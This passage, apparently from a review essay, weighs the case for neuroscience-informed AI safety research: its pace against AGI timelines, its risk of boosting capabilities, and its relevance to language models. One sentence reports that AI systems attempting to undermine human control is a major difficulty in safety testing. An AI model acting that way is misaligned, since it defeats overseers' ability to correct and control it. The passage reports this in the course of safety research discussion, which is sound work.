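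If the roadmap's seven-year programme began in January 2027, it would finish at the end of 2033, after most of that range had passed. Researchers would still need to interpret the data, turn what they learned into a training method, and show that the method made an AI system safer. A funding delay would push all of these steps back.

Supporters reply that the past pace of neuroscience is a poor guide to its future. The essay in The Transmitter cites better recording technology, a decade of investment by the BRAIN Initiative, and new kinds of research organisation. AI can also help analyse the results. However, many delays come from physical work, such as preparing tissue, imaging it and recording from living animals. Faster analysis would shorten those steps only indirectly, for example by showing researchers which measurements they could leave out.

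Research that uses existing knowledge is easier to defend. At the end of 2024, Byrnes published a sketch of how human social instincts might work. According to *My AGI safety research*, he then "sensed diminishing returns on puzzling over neuroscience" and decided to apply what he had learned to alignment. A theorist can do this within the shorter forecasts, and so can an interpretability team that borrows a control from a lesion study. But Byrnes's choice weakens the argument for large new datasets, because he has probably made more use of neuroscience than any other safety researcher, and he no longer thought studying more of it was the best use of his time.

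The remaining argument for the slower projects is that AGI may come late enough for them to help. A brain map finished in the mid-2030s would be too late if AGI came early in Byrnes's 5-to-25-year forecast, but could still matter if it came later. The strength of this argument depends on how likely AGI is to come late, and on whether the same money could reduce more risk by funding work that would also help if AGI came early.

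### Whether it would make AI more capable first

Byrnes also gives the clearest version of the objection that brain research could increase the danger. He thinks a brain-like AGI might need little more than the learning algorithm, curiosity, and a drive to attend to human language, which could rely on an existing speech-recognition program. He says a competent researcher might get these parts right after a few attempts, but that understanding everything in the hypothalamus and brainstem would be far harder.

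By this reasoning, publishing research on the cortex is riskier than publishing research on social instincts. A full account of how the cortex learns would give developers the part they most need, and could make a dangerous system possible years before anyone knew how to give it good motives. An account of how the brainstem produces compassion would add much less capability, since in Byrnes's view an AGI could work without compassion. He has praised Jeff Hawkins, who develops theories of the cortex for use in AI, for taking responsibility for where such work could lead, but he rejects Hawkins's conclusion that the result would be safe.

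The distinction is less clear in practice, because innate rewards may also help an animal learn. Adam Marblestone told Patel that the brain's specialised loss functions may form a curriculum, with different ones active at different stages of development. If he is right, this could help explain why people learn from much less data than language models do. Research on the steering subsystem would then be valuable to any company that wanted to train models more cheaply, whether or not it cared about safety.

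Much of the field also openly aims to improve capability. In their 2026 roadmap, Zador and colleagues recommend designing a robot's body and controller together, having AI systems learn over several timescales, and using circuits that compute only when something changes. These recommendations would mostly make AI more capable or efficient.

Mineault argued for using the same science protectively in an eight-minute talk in Bangkok in November 2024. He connected NeuroAI to "d/acc" (defensive acceleration), the idea that people should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He argued that brain-inspired AI could support such technologies and make AI more secure. Resistance to adversarial examples fits the idea fairly well, since an image filter that nobody can fool protects the people who rely on it. But it would also make a military drone harder to confuse, so whether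 it favours defence depends on who uses it.

This objection is in some tension with the one about speed. If neuroscience is too slow to make AI safer, it may also be too slow to make AI much more capable. Both objections can hold if researchers discover a simple learning algorithm first and work out the complicated social drives much later. Byrnes fears roughly this order. A funder who shares that fear could still support brain research, but would have reason to start with the hypothalamus and brainstem and to ask in advance who would use the results.

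### Whether it applies to language models

The third general objection is that the systems companies are building aren't much like brains. It came up soon after the 2022 call for NeuroAI, in the forum discussion *AI researchers announce NeuroAI agenda*. One participant said that AI researchers were moving quickly towards "extrapolation from current systems", though from a low starting point. The post's author answered that Bengio, LeCun and other prominent researchers had signed the paper. Their signatures showed that the view had distinguished supporters, but it could still have been becoming less common.

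Marblestone accepts the objection's main point, since he thinks Byrnes's theory matters little if language models are enough for general intelligence. The field has largely acted on that possibility. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models step by step after problems appear. According to Arb, they start from the idea that language models don't seem very dangerous and might develop into AGI.

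One reply is that language models will not be enough for general intelligence. According to the summary *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes thinks that benchmarks and "book smarts" hide large gaps in models' ability to plan and act alone over long periods. But Bengio, Kankanhalli and their colleagues describe a sharp rise in the use and autonomy of AI agents since 2025, and developers now use AI systems to oversee other AI systems. This progress makes the gaps a weaker reason to expect a different kind of AI, though it doesn't prove that language models will reach general intelligence.

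In a note to the 2024 review, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, doubted that plain language models would transform the world. If they did, she expected it to be because they were "implicitly doing RL 'under the hood'", where RL means reinforcement learning. Companies also use reinforcement learning explicitly to train chatbots and agents. Research on how rewards shape motives could therefore be relevant to language models, although the rewards companies use have little in common with hunger or affection.

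Others have argued that artificial networks resemble brains more closely than they appear to. The forum page *What's the problem & Why work on it now* argues that safety researchers shouldn't dismiss neuroscience as irrelevant, because neuroscientists have since 2014 found "astonishing evidence" of correspondences between artificial networks and brain regions. The correspondences are real, but they mostly concern how networks represent images, sounds and words, and they give little reason to think that a language model has anything like a person's drives.

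Readers of Byrnes's series have made the more specific criticism that today's chatbots are helpful and docile in most situations without anything like a brainstem. One reader suggested that if a cortex is safe by itself, developers should perhaps build something like a cortex and direct it with text prompts, instead of copying the biological system of drives. Byrnes replies that the good behaviour of language models is irrelevant to brain-like AGI because the two work too differently. If he is right, that behaviour is not evidence against his prediction, but his theory may also offer little help with the models people use now. The models' good behaviour also has limits. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes attempts by AI systems to undermine human control as a major difficulty in safety testing.

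Another reader proposed combining the two approaches. A trained language model would take the place of the learning subsystem, and a separate set of rewards would point to concepts the model already had. A developer might, for example, let the model act in a text-based game and use simple rules about the text to decide when to reward it. Byrnes said this resembled his own plan for "mediocre alignment". The combined approach would work without growing a humanlike mind from scratch or mapping the hypothalamus. But the developer would need a reliable way to find a concept such as "kindness" inside the model, and to check that it still meant the same thing after further training.
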